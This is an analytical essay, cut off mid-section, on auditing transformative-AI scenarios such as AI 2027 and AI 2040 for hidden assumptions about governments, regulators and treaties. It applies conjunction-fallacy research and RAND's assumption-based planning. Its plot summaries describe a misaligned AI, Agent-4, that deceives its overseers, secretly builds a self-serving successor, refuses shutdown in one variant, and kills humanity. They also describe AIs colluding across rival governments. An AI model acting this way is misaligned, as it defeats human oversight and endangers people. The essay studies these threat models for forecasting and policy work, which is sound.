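# Auditing transformative AI scenarios for hidden assumptions about institutions

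## What AI scenarios assume about institutions without saying so

An AI scenario describes a sequence of events, with their causes, that leads from the present to a possible future and in which artificial intelligence causes much of the change. Governments use such scenarios to test policies before adopting them, and researchers use them to argue about what is coming and what to do about it. The method is much older than the current interest in AI. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces it to military planning and public policy work in the 1950s.

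AI scenarios tend to treat the technology carefully, with estimates of computing power, research speed and dates, often backed by long supplements. They also depend on governments, regulators and treaties behaving in particular ways, but these assumptions are often less carefully worked out. A scenario may have a legislature do nothing for two years, or rival powers pass the same law within a few months, without explaining why. Auditing a scenario means finding the claims about institutions on which it relies, checking whether they are consistent with each other, and working out how much of the conclusion would still hold if one of them were false.

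"Institution" here means both the rules that govern how people and states deal with one another and the bodies that make and apply them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an institution, and so is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states comply with it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system able to do most office and laboratory work would probably count, but a better translation app would not.

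### Forecasts, recommendations and explorations

Futures researchers sort scenarios by the question behind them. In the version Barnett and colleagues repeat, predictive scenarios are about what will happen, explorative ones about what can happen, and normative ones about how to reach a chosen target.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "a company will automate most of its AI research by 2028". A recommendation is a claim about what somebody should do, such as "the United States and China should inspect each other's data centres". Someone who forecasts a treaty needs to give the reader reasons to think that states will sign it. Someone who recommends a treaty may suppose that states sign it, but still needs to give reasons to think that they could, and that the treaty would then work.

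The most widely discussed forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and describes month by month how that might happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research until a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using a system that may be deceiving them. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop using it, bring in outside researchers, and end up with a superintelligence that obeys a small group of officials and company leaders. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aimed for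 predictive accuracy and are not recommending any course of action. They wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a note added in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Fifteen months later the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and so delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026 and co-author Thomas Larsen's call to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The group describes Plan A as primarily a recommendation. It does not expect governments to carry out the plan, but it intends the effects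 that follow in the story as predictions. This matters for an audit because it makes Plan A a forecast whose first step is a recommendation.

Other reports present several futures side by side. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) has five scenarios with two endings each, which differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control the result. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has another five, for use across the British government. They range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task. The report deliberately gives no estimate of how likely each one is.

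By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That would give societies time to adjust by fairly ordinary means.

### Hidden assumptions and their look-alikes

A stated assumption is one that the author tells the reader about. For example, the Government Office for Science says it left all policy interventions by the British government out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them.

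A hidden assumption is a claim that a scenario needs for its conclusion but does not state or defend. "Plateau", one of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, opens with four baseline assumptions, all about technology and markets: AI companies run short of good data, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt the technology slowly, and funding dries up. In one of its two endings, someone strips the safeguards from a powerful open model in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. By the middle of 2028, the United States, the European Union and China have passed harmonised laws against openly publishing models above a certain training size. This ending assumes that three rival legislatures can agree on one technical threshold in about half a year, during a trade war, but the opening list does not include that assumption.

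Whether that claim counts as a hidden assumption depends on which conclusion is being audited. The ending's warning that open models can feed a wave of cyberattacks does not depend on the laws, since the attacks come first. The ending closes with small firms that have no choice but to buy protection from closed-source vendors. This outcome does seem to depend on the laws, because some of those firms would have free defences if developers could go on publishing strong open models. An auditor therefore has to write down the conclusion before looking for the assumptions it depends on.

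Simplifications and omissions that change nothing can be mistaken for hidden assumptions. In a simplification, an author knowingly tells less than the truth to keep the story short. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues show OpenBrain releasing a few big models and explain in a note that a real company would release more often. Including the other releases would lengthen the text without changing the argument. As an example of an omission that changes nothing, "Plateau" never names the EU member state that nearly catches up with the American and Chinese leaders. The rest would read the same whether the country was France or Germany.

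The last thing that can be mistaken for a hidden assumption is an openly stated premise. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the prose of *AI 2027* and a little of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" in the scenario, while every other country has to behave believably. The wise American president is therefore not a hidden assumption. The AI Futures Project also publishes a supplement on Plan A's assumptions, and an auditor should read a scenario's supplements before calling any assumption hidden.

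Plan A openly assumes that America acts wisely, but that assumption does not cover the Consortium, a group of states that makes large decisions about which AI systems to allow. In the scenario, it makes them well. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan gives no procedure for reaching these decisions, and that a reader cannot tell whether the members' good judgement is a forecast or a hope. A member of the Plan A team replied beneath the critique that they had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen little, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would improve on the present. This may well be a sound defence of the recommendation, but it does not support the prediction that such a body would choose well.

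An auditor can separate these cases by supposing the claim is false and checking whether the scenario's ending still follows. If it does, the claim was a simplification or a harmless omission. If it doesn't, the auditor looks for where the author stated the claim and gave reasons for it. If there is no such place, the assumption is hidden.

### Why detail makes assumptions hard to see

A long, specific scenario is in one respect easier to check than a vague one, but the detail also makes it feel more likely, which is a well-documented psychological effect.

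Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because whenever the detailed story is true, the simpler one is true too. Formally, P(A and B) ≤ P(B) for any two events A and B. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people regularly judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In one version, as Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount, 85 percent of respondents chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

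In Linda's case, the error comes from judging by resemblance. People also make it when details are linked by cause, as they mostly are in scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man drawn at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The share fell to 29 percent when the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, which removed the causal link.

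They then tested forecasts. Each respondent saw only one version of a problem, either an outcome alone or the same outcome preceded by a possible cause, and estimated its probability for 1983. Some respondents were students, and 115 were participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the participants were professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work.

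| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Respondents | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (in the second version, a flood after the quake) | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

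The figures are geometric means. In each pair, the longer story got the higher estimate, though it cannot be more likely than the shorter one. For the diplomatic break, the estimate was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause than how likely the two are together, and that their answer to the easier question raises their estimate for the harder one.

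Some psychologists have objected that the Linda result is partly due to language, since a respondent who sees both options may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. That objection applies less to the Istanbul experiment, where nobody compared the two versions. But the professionals there were estimating events that they all thought very improbable, so a shift of a third of a percentage point may mean little. No one in these experiments read anything as long as *AI 2027*, either. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size for a full scenario is unknown.

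A scenario's chain of events might include four institutional steps: a regulator notices a dangerous training run, the legislature gives it power to intervene within the year, a rival government accepts the same limit, and inspectors get into the buildings. If each step has a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. A reader who finds each step plausible will probably think the whole story is more likely than not. Because each event makes the next one look natural, the reader also doesn't question the assumptions behind it, such as whether the regulator has any staff.

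*Burdensome Details*, a forum essay on the Istanbul experiment, recommends cutting one's estimate by at least a factor of four for the added event. Applying the same reduction to every detail is too crude for auditing, because a detail that follows almost automatically from the rest of the story should barely lower the estimate, while one that needs three governments to cooperate should lower it a lot.

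In 1982, the same two psychologists described a related habit they called the simulation heuristic. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a story that ends with it. This probably favours some institutions over others, since a president's phone call or a committee's split vote is easier to picture than two years of hiring inspectors, though a treaty may depend far more on the hiring. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that judging by scenarios makes a plan's success seem too likely, because success comes about through one sequence of likely steps, while failure can come about in many ways that each look improbable. Anyone who writes a story in which a policy works may make this mistake.

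Imagining more futures is only a partial remedy. Philip Tetlock, who tracked political experts' predictions for about twenty years, reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that scenario exercises inflated the experts' probabilities. Each possibility seemed more likely once they had pictured it, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives three rival outcomes 50, 30 and 20 percent, then dwells on each in turn and raises them to 60, 45 and 35. Each revision feels reasonable, but the total is now 140 percent.

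Tetlock's experts had another habit that bears even more directly on institutions. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, they almost always worked out their odds as if their own picture of the world were correct. Write V for such a picture, say "governments act only after a disaster", and E for some event in the scenario. The full calculation is

P(E) = P(E given V) × P(V) + P(E given not V) × P(not V).

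If an author is 60 percent sure of V, a general view of what governments are like, and event E has an 80 percent chance when V is true and a 20 percent chance when it is false, then the author should give E a 56 percent chance. An author who ignores the possibility that V is false writes down 80 percent. Every number in the scenario depends on V, though the text never states it. Surprises do not reliably change such views. Collins reports that after an unexpected result, the experts Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, shifted their beliefs by only about 19 percent of what probability theory required, while the more eclectic "foxes" shifted theirs by about 59 percent.

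Detailed scenarios are still useful. The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, a test it calls scenario scrutiny. This is a fair argument for detail, because a vague proposal rests on as many assumptions as a specific one but makes them harder to find. Readers can use the detail to check, step by step, what each event requires, though it misleads them if they want to know how likely the story is.

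A low probability for the whole story also doesn't refute its conclusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues present theirs as one of many possible futures. If a hundred different stories all end in a loss of control, that ending can be likely even though each story is very unlikely. An auditor needs to find the claims about institutions that all those stories share.

### Too capable or too passive

Authors can credit institutions with more or less than they could manage. The harmonised laws in "Plateau" seem to credit them with more. Friedman makes a similar charge against Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the concessions that would make a deal attractive to China are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. Sometimes an author gives a reason for the unusual competence, and an audit then needs to examine that reason. In Astral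 Codex Ten, Alexander asks where Plan A's politicians find the will to solve so many problems, and points to trustworthy AI forecasters that would advise voters and leaders. This explanation still assumes that people would take the advice.

The opposite error is to treat institutions as fixed while everything around them changes. The American government in *AI 2027* fits this description only in part. It works hard to win the AI race, wiretapping OpenBrain's employees and drawing up plans to seize other companies' data centres, but does little to slow it. OpenBrain's competitors ask for regulation too late, and Chinese approaches about arms control lead nowhere. *AI 2027* gives the government a motive, fear of losing to China, so its passivity is at least partly argued for, though this doesn't settle how much the ending depends on that passivity.

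Readers can also introduce the assumption that institutions are passive after a scenario is published. The British scenarios leave out British policy by design, which is sensible for testing, but a reader who quotes "Take-Off" as a prediction turns that omission into a claim that the government will do nothing. *AI as Normal Technology* should be checked for the opposite assumption, since its calmer outlook requires courts, regulators and employers to adapt about as fast as the technology spreads.

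Both errors concern three questions an auditor can ask about any scenario, hopeful or grim: what governments can do, what they can enforce, and what they can agree on. What they can do depends on state capacity, a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide, and carry out its decisions. Enforcement means detecting that someone has broken a rule, establishing who it was, and imposing a penalty. Agreement requires coordination, which means several actors reaching and keeping an arrangement that each might gain by leaving.

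The ban in "Plateau" raises all three. Officials would have to know how much computing power went into a model, and legislators would have to act on it within months. When a banned model turned up online, somebody would have to find who had posted it and reach that person, possibly in a country outside the agreement. Washington, Brussels and Beijing would each have to keep the ban while suspecting that the others were quietly letting their own developers publish. In the same ending, an AI summit draws mostly Western countries, which makes such cooperation seem less likely.

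## Which assumptions carry the conclusion

A full-length scenario may rest on hundreds of assumptions. An auditor can't examine them all with equal care and doesn't need to, because most could be false without changing the ending. While helping the US Army plan for the twenty-first century, RAND, an American non-profit research institute, developed a way to find the few that matter. The Army's planners had been projecting current trends into a likely future, which was reasonable during the Cold War but risky after the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting instead from the assumptions behind an existing plan.

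### The five steps

In this method, an assumption is any claim about the future that an organisation's current operations or plans depend on. Dewar and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the definition. A plan can depend on the claim that "the Russian army is the main threat" whether that claim is a fact or a judgement.

In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates the method's five steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio.

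1. Identify the assumptions. The guest is free on Friday, the patio has a table, the evening is warm and the car starts.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success rests heavily on it, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it false within the period the plan covers. The guest's being free is load-bearing. On a first date it is also vulnerable, but on a spouse's birthday it is fairly safe.
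3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that an assumption has failed or is close to failing. A forecast of evening rain on Friday morning is a signpost for the warm evening.
4. Design shaping actions, which affect whether the assumption holds. Booking a table is one, and so is having an unreliable car repaired.
5. Design hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption's failure. The host might ask a neighbour in advance whether their car would be available on Friday.

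The last three steps need the results of the first two, but planners can take them in any order.

How vulnerable an assumption is depends on how far ahead the planners look, since any assumption can fail given unlimited time. Dewar and colleagues look for changes from today that could plausibly happen within the planning period and are relevant to the plan. They warn against underestimating how fast things can change and against dismissing a development as irrelevant. Swiss watchmakers, for example, built the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity.

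A signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. If a scenario depends on two governments limiting their AI training, a joint statement promising limits would be a poor signpost, because either government could sign it and keep training as before. The first visit by foreign inspectors to a working data centre would be a better one.

To hedge against an assumption failing, Dewar and colleagues recommend describing a fictional but plausible world in which it has already failed, then asking what the organisation would wish it had done. The method therefore produces its own scenarios, each built around one failed assumption.

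The evidence that this method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar says that a typical application turns up one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. This surprised him, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered that possibility. The 1993 report concedes that no short-term result can prove a planning method, and it proposes judging the method by whether planners find it useful. That is a low standard, and the people reporting success developed the method. Weak evidence matters less here, though, because an auditor needs the method only to decide which assumptions to examine first.

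### Finding what nobody wrote down

Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine they print as examples, only the implicit ones seemed important on reflection. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective. The doctrine depended on those weapons, but the draft did not cover what to do if they failed.

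If a scenario relies on an inspection agency and never mentions what would happen if the agency missed something, its author has probably assumed that the agency won't miss anything. Dewar and colleagues infer implicit assumptions by combining evidence of where the plan relies on something, how much damage its failure would do, and the lack of any fallback.

They also work backwards from actions. For each statement about what an organisation will do, they ask what would have to be true for that to be a sensible choice. Statements that reflect a choice between alternatives are the most revealing. "We will stress offensive operations" implies something about the enemy, while "we will produce the best soldiers" implies very little, since no army sets out to produce bad ones. In an AI scenario, "the government lets the company keep its chief executive" is more useful than "the government takes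 AI seriously", because the auditor can ask why keeping the executive looked better than replacing them.

Dewar adds that a solution can bring in assumptions of its own. In his example, a company responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factories, and then depends on interest rates staying stable for three years. Scenario authors who solve a problem by creating a regulator likewise assume that the regulator will find staff. Other assumptions were once explicit, but people have relied on them for so long that they no longer notice or question them.

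Documents are the best starting point, but interviews, speeches, testimony and earlier studies also help. Dewar also recommends showing the finished list to outsiders and telling them that it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, which encourages them to point out obvious omissions. Dewar and colleagues distinguish assumptions that nobody has recognised from those that people have suppressed, such as the Army's assumption that it would still exist as a separate service in 15 years. A forecaster who regularly briefs politicians might likewise prefer not to write down their low expectations of those politicians.

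### The negation test

People easily confuse how much an assumption matters with how likely it is to fail. The examples below come from an imaginary scenario that concludes a treaty between the United States and China will keep AI training runs below a fixed size until 2032.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Load-bearing** | Each side keeps admitting the other's inspectors after a change of leader | Both governments can still shut down a large data centre on their own territory |
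| **Not load-bearing** | The senator who led the campaign for ratification later keeps her seat | The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its headquarters in Vienna |

The assumptions about the inspectors deserve most of an auditor's time. The senator's defeat probably changes nothing once the treaty is in force, though she may get more of the reader's attention because elections are dramatic. The assumption that governments have power over data centres looks safe until 2032, but would look less safe in a scenario that ran to 2045 and had AI systems guarding the buildings.

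The negation test separates the upper row from the lower one. It comes from the 1993 report, which calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the organisation's operations or plans. (Dewar later replaced "important" with "load-bearing".) The report applies the test to the assumption that the Army will fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to do this, but it would operate the same way if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not important in this sense.

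To apply the test, an auditor replaces the assumption with the most plausible alternative, works out how later events would change, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. If a scenario has Congress do nothing about AI in 2027, for example, the auditor should try a law that requires companies to report their internal models before trying a complete ban. The auditor must also let the characters respond to the change. A company that loses a court case will appeal, lobby or move its servers, and leaving out such reactions makes assumptions look more important than they are.

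### Applying the method to a forecast

RAND built the method for organisations that can change their plans. A forecast has authors but no owner who can act on it, so parts of the method need adjusting.

An assumption in a plan is load-bearing if its failure would make the organisation act differently. A forecast contains no such decision, so the auditor has to ask whether the conclusion would change. Forecasts also treat more things as assumptions. Dewar and colleagues concentrated on matters over which the Army had little or no control, and in a forecast everybody's behaviour falls into that category. "The President refuses a treaty" is therefore an assumption that needs evidence when it appears in a forecast, although it would be a decision in a White House plan.

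Signposts work almost the same way for a forecast as for a plan, except that they prompt someone to revise the forecast instead of the plan. Shaping and hedging actions are left to readers with plans of their own, such as a legislator or a company's security chief. A planner usually tries to protect a plan's assumptions, but readers of a grim forecast may want to make one fail. The 1993 definition of a shaping action covers both. If these readers succeed, the forecast will turn out wrong partly because people believed it, so anyone grading it later should record which assumption failed and why.

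A more basic objection is that ranking assumptions makes no sense for a story. Each event in *AI 2027* helps cause the next, so the scenario's conclusion depends on every one of them.

A scenario's exact sequence of events depends on every assumption in it. A broader conclusion, such as "humans lose control to an AI that they failed to check", depends much less on each one. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal an American AI model called Agent-2 in February 2027, which helps China's leading company stay close behind its American rival, OpenBrain. Fear of losing that race then becomes the main argument against slowing down. If the theft had failed but China had stayed close through its own research, the argument would have been just as strong. The broader conclusion therefore depends on a rival being close behind, and the theft is only one way that could happen. Forecasters can put numbers on how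 much each assumption matters, but a rough ranking is enough to start with.

The objection still has some force, because "something else would have caused it" is also an assumption, and an author could use it to defend any step. The auditor should therefore ask for a specific substitute and check that it would not fail for the same reason as the original. In *AI 2027*, an OpenBrain insider leaks a damaging memo in October 2027. Five months earlier, the company had sidelined or dismissed employees who sympathised with AI safety, for fear that they would talk. If the leaker had kept quiet, any colleague who came forward instead would have had to be from the same reduced group.

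### What governments do in *AI 2027*

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, about 50 American officials know what Agent-2 can do in January 2027. Fifteen work in the White House and only five at the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. OpenBrain briefs defence and security officials in February, mainly because it sees the executive branch as the only body that could stop it. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Advisers from the technology industry persuade the President not to nationalise the company, and he adds security requirements to its defence contract instead.

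In Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US government starts to take AI seriously in early 2027, and at first it responds mostly by competing harder. By May, the President has seen an early version of the next system, Agent-3, and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent. America's allies know much less. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British government hears nothing about the systems used inside the company.

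China starts centralising its AI research in mid-2026, eventually merging its best researchers into a collective led by one company, DeepCent. After the theft of Agent-2, China still has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and by August 2027 it wants an arms control treaty.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Their memo reaches the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, already nervous, amends OpenBrain's contract to create the Oversight Committee, the group of executives and officials whose vote splits the story into two branches. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain at the time.

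In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that serves its own interests, and the committee gives the new system more and more freedom. China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President turns them down. AI advisers spread through the government and the armed forces, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

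In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Outside researchers help catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American competitors and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the President. Talks with China in December make no progress. A treaty follows in July 2028, after the American AI bargains secretly with a Chinese AI that is willing to betray its own government.

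### Eight assumptions and their opposites

The table shows the results of the negation test for eight institutional assumptions. The conclusions tested are that a misaligned AI takes control from humans in the race ending and that humans keep control in the slowdown ending. The verdicts are judgements, and another auditor could reasonably disagree with some.

| Assumption | A plausible opposite | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
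|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and the courts do not restrain OpenBrain | A judge or a new law freezes Agent-4 for three months | Probably fails | Survives |
| Few people outside OpenBrain know what its systems can do | The company has to brief Congress from January 2027 | Probably survives | Survives |
| An insider leaks the memo | Nobody leaks it | Survives | Probably fails |
| The committee can overrule the company | It can only advise | Survives | Probably fails |
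| China is about two months behind | China is a year behind | Less likely | Survives more easily |
| Washington refuses a treaty | It accepts a verified pause in November 2027 | Probably fails | Survives by another route |
| Rival companies give up their computing power | They sue | Unaffected | Probably fails |
| Nobody on the committee seizes power | One faction does | Unaffected | Survives, but democracy may not |

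Kokotajlo and colleagues state in a footnote their assumption that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. By October, many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, so Congress mainly lacks time. The committee forms and votes within weeks of the leak, and Agent-4's successor is running in November. A three-month freeze would give researchers time for the kind of investigation that exposes Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. The conclusion therefore depends on this assumption, which is not very vulnerable over six weeks but would be over a year.

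Secrecy seems to matter less than one might expect. In its list of lessons from the scenario, the AI Futures Project argues that secrecy leaves a small group making pivotal decisions with little oversight. But the President and his advisers are well informed by May, and they choose to keep racing. Briefing more politicians in January might only have meant that more of them feared China. The briefings could have changed the outcome if some of those politicians had started on legislation at once, so the verdict is only "probably".

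The slowdown ending depends more on the leak and the committee's authority than the race ending does. Without the leak, OpenBrain's leaders would have faced much less pressure and would probably have kept using Agent-4, as they were inclined to do in September, which leads to the race ending. The slowdown happens because of public anger and the committee members' own fears, and it requires a body that can make the company stop.

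Perhaps the scenario's best-hidden assumption is that the committee would be so evenly divided. Two members changing sides would reverse the result, but the story does not explain who chose the members, how the company's people and the officials voted, or what would happen in a tie. The AI Futures Project points out that those making the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down, so a vote to stop requires several people to act against their own interests. The vote might not have been close if the committee had included a few more executives, or a judge and two outside scientists.

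If China were a year behind, the main argument for continuing would lose most of its force, though OpenBrain's leaders would still want to stay ahead of their American competitors. The conclusion also depends on the refusal of a treaty, provided that the treaty would have paused Agent-4's work on its successor and that both sides could have verified the pause. The assumption that a treaty would be refused looks weak, because most of the American public supports negotiating in the race ending.

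The transfer of computing power matters only in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down and the transfer gives it five times DeepCent's resources. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in a note that the transfer would be a political and legal nightmare if the rival chief executives resisted. They avoid the problem by having the executives accept token payments and seats in the new organisation. If even one company won an injunction, the slowdown might leave China ahead with a misaligned AI. How much the last assumption matters depends on what a reader means by a good ending. An appendix to the scenario leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. If it doesn't, humans remain in control, but only the few on the committee.

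The race ending only requires institutions to behave much as usual for a few weeks, while the slowdown ending requires them to do several unusual things in a row. The race ending is therefore less sensitive to wrong assumptions about government. That doesn't make it more likely overall, because it depends heavily on technical assumptions, above all that Agent-4 is misaligned and that the company's quick fixes fail. Everything after 2027 also requires that nobody can defend against a superintelligent AI, an assumption that the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin disputed in his reply to the scenario.

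The AI Futures Project has tried a kind of negation test itself. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later variant of the scenario, makes two main changes, one of which is that Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. It lists a somewhat more competent American government only among the minor differences, which suggests that the AI Futures Project did not expect this change to matter much. But because several things change at once, the variant can't show what effect a better government would have by itself. A cleaner test would change only the government's competence.

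Readers with responsibilities of their own can continue with the remaining steps. For the leak, a legislator could look for signposts such as a company dismissing its safety staff or adding stricter confidentiality terms to their contracts. Legal protection for whistleblowers would be a shaping action, since it makes a leak more likely when there is something to report. A rule that companies must send serious safety findings to a regulator would be a hedging action, because the warning would get out even if no employee dared to leak it.

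### Why the slowdown ending needs so much luck

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the slowdown ending needs miracles. The table lists some candidates: the leak, a close vote that goes the right way, and competitors who hand over their main asset. Others are technical. Isolated copies of Agent-4 have to contradict one another when researchers question them, and OpenBrain has to find a training method that produces an AI with the right goals within about two months. Later, the committee must keep the 2028 election mostly fair while it controls an AI that is the most persuasive campaign adviser in history.

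The scenario's authors largely agree. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. They then returned to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control from there. They say the resulting ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and represents muddling through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They published it partly to draw criticism from more optimistic readers, and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to them to be aiming for something similar. They invited the companies to describe their aims in about ten pages.

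The two endings are therefore different kinds of claim. In the race ending, the authors predict what would follow from the vote to continue. In the slowdown ending, they started with the result and looked for the most believable way to reach it, so they made the assumptions that the result needs. Showing that these assumptions are unlikely does not contradict the authors, who never claimed they were likely. But it is a reason not to treat the two endings as equally likely just because the story gives them equal space, and a reason to doubt any company's actual plan that resembles the slowdown.

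### The record so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Scores on a standard programming benchmark, for example, rose more slowly than predicted, while the leading company's revenue grew slightly faster. The review judges most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

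These grades contain almost no evidence about institutions. The part of the story set in 2025 hardly mentions government, except that OpenBrain assures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests. The graders quote that passage but comment only on what AI can do for hackers and makers of biological weapons. The first important political predictions are set in 2026. In the story, China begins to nationalise its AI research in the middle of that year, and late in the year the Pentagon quietly starts to contract with OpenBrain and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

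An independent scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, follows 53 predictions. About a year after publication, it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as just emerging and nine as not yet testable. These totals don't show whether the political predictions have done worse than the technical ones. To find out, graders would have to score the two groups separately and leave out the predictions about 2027 until they come due.

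*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, offers a rough comparison. It predicted that the American government would launch a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Two years later, a forum scorecard found that national-security agencies were becoming more involved but that no such project existed, and it left the prediction open. This fits the early part of *AI 2027*, where officials work with a private company and decide against taking it over, but it is not evidence about whether they would create a committee with the power to stop such a company.

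Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, expects that they won't, and also rejects the story's prediction that Chinese spies will steal a model. But the disagreement is partly about technology, since Lunt does not expect AI teams to bring back an older model for safety reasons. If 2027 ends without an oversight committee, that may be because governments are more passive than Kokotajlo and colleagues thought, or because nothing as alarming as Agent-4 appeared. Before graders mark the predicted government response as wrong, they will need to check whether the event that was supposed to prompt it took place.

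One result from the February grading does bear on the institutional assumptions. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it, but the AI Futures Project found a lead of only zero to two months between the top American companies. A committee at a single company has much less power in such a close race. If it voted to stop, the next company might reach the same point within weeks, with no such committee. In the slowdown ending, the President closes the other projects only after the vote. With a smaller lead, the government would probably have to restrain several companies at the same time, so the conclusion would depend even more on their cooperation.

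The slower pace could also change who is in office. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project calculated that the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the story, would run from about mid-2028 to mid-2030. If every event kept its relative place, the committee would vote around the beginning of 2030. *AI 2027 Tracker* reports that Kokotajlo has since moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On either date, much of the transition could fall after January 2029, when a new presidential term begins. The President who has to deal with Agent-4 might then be a different person from the one who takes advice from the technology industry in February 2027, possibly from a different party, and Congress would have had two more years to pass a law.

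## Whether the assumptions fit together

The negation test changes one assumption at a time, so it can miss faults that appear only when an auditor looks at several together. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the President first declines to nationalise OpenBrain and later closes the AI projects of five other companies. Each decision is believable by itself, but together they need an explanation, which the story provides through a leaked memo and a public outcry between the two. Without the leak, the decisions would fit together badly, and testing either one alone might not reveal the problem.

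### Contradiction, tension and improbability

A scenario is internally consistent if its parts can all be true together and do not undermine one another. Critics who call a scenario inconsistent may mean any of several faults, not all of which make it inconsistent by this definition.

A scenario contains a logical contradiction if its claims cannot all be true, whatever the world is like. If a scenario says that China never joins a treaty and also that China withdraws from it in 2031, the author has made a mistake and has to remove one of the two claims.

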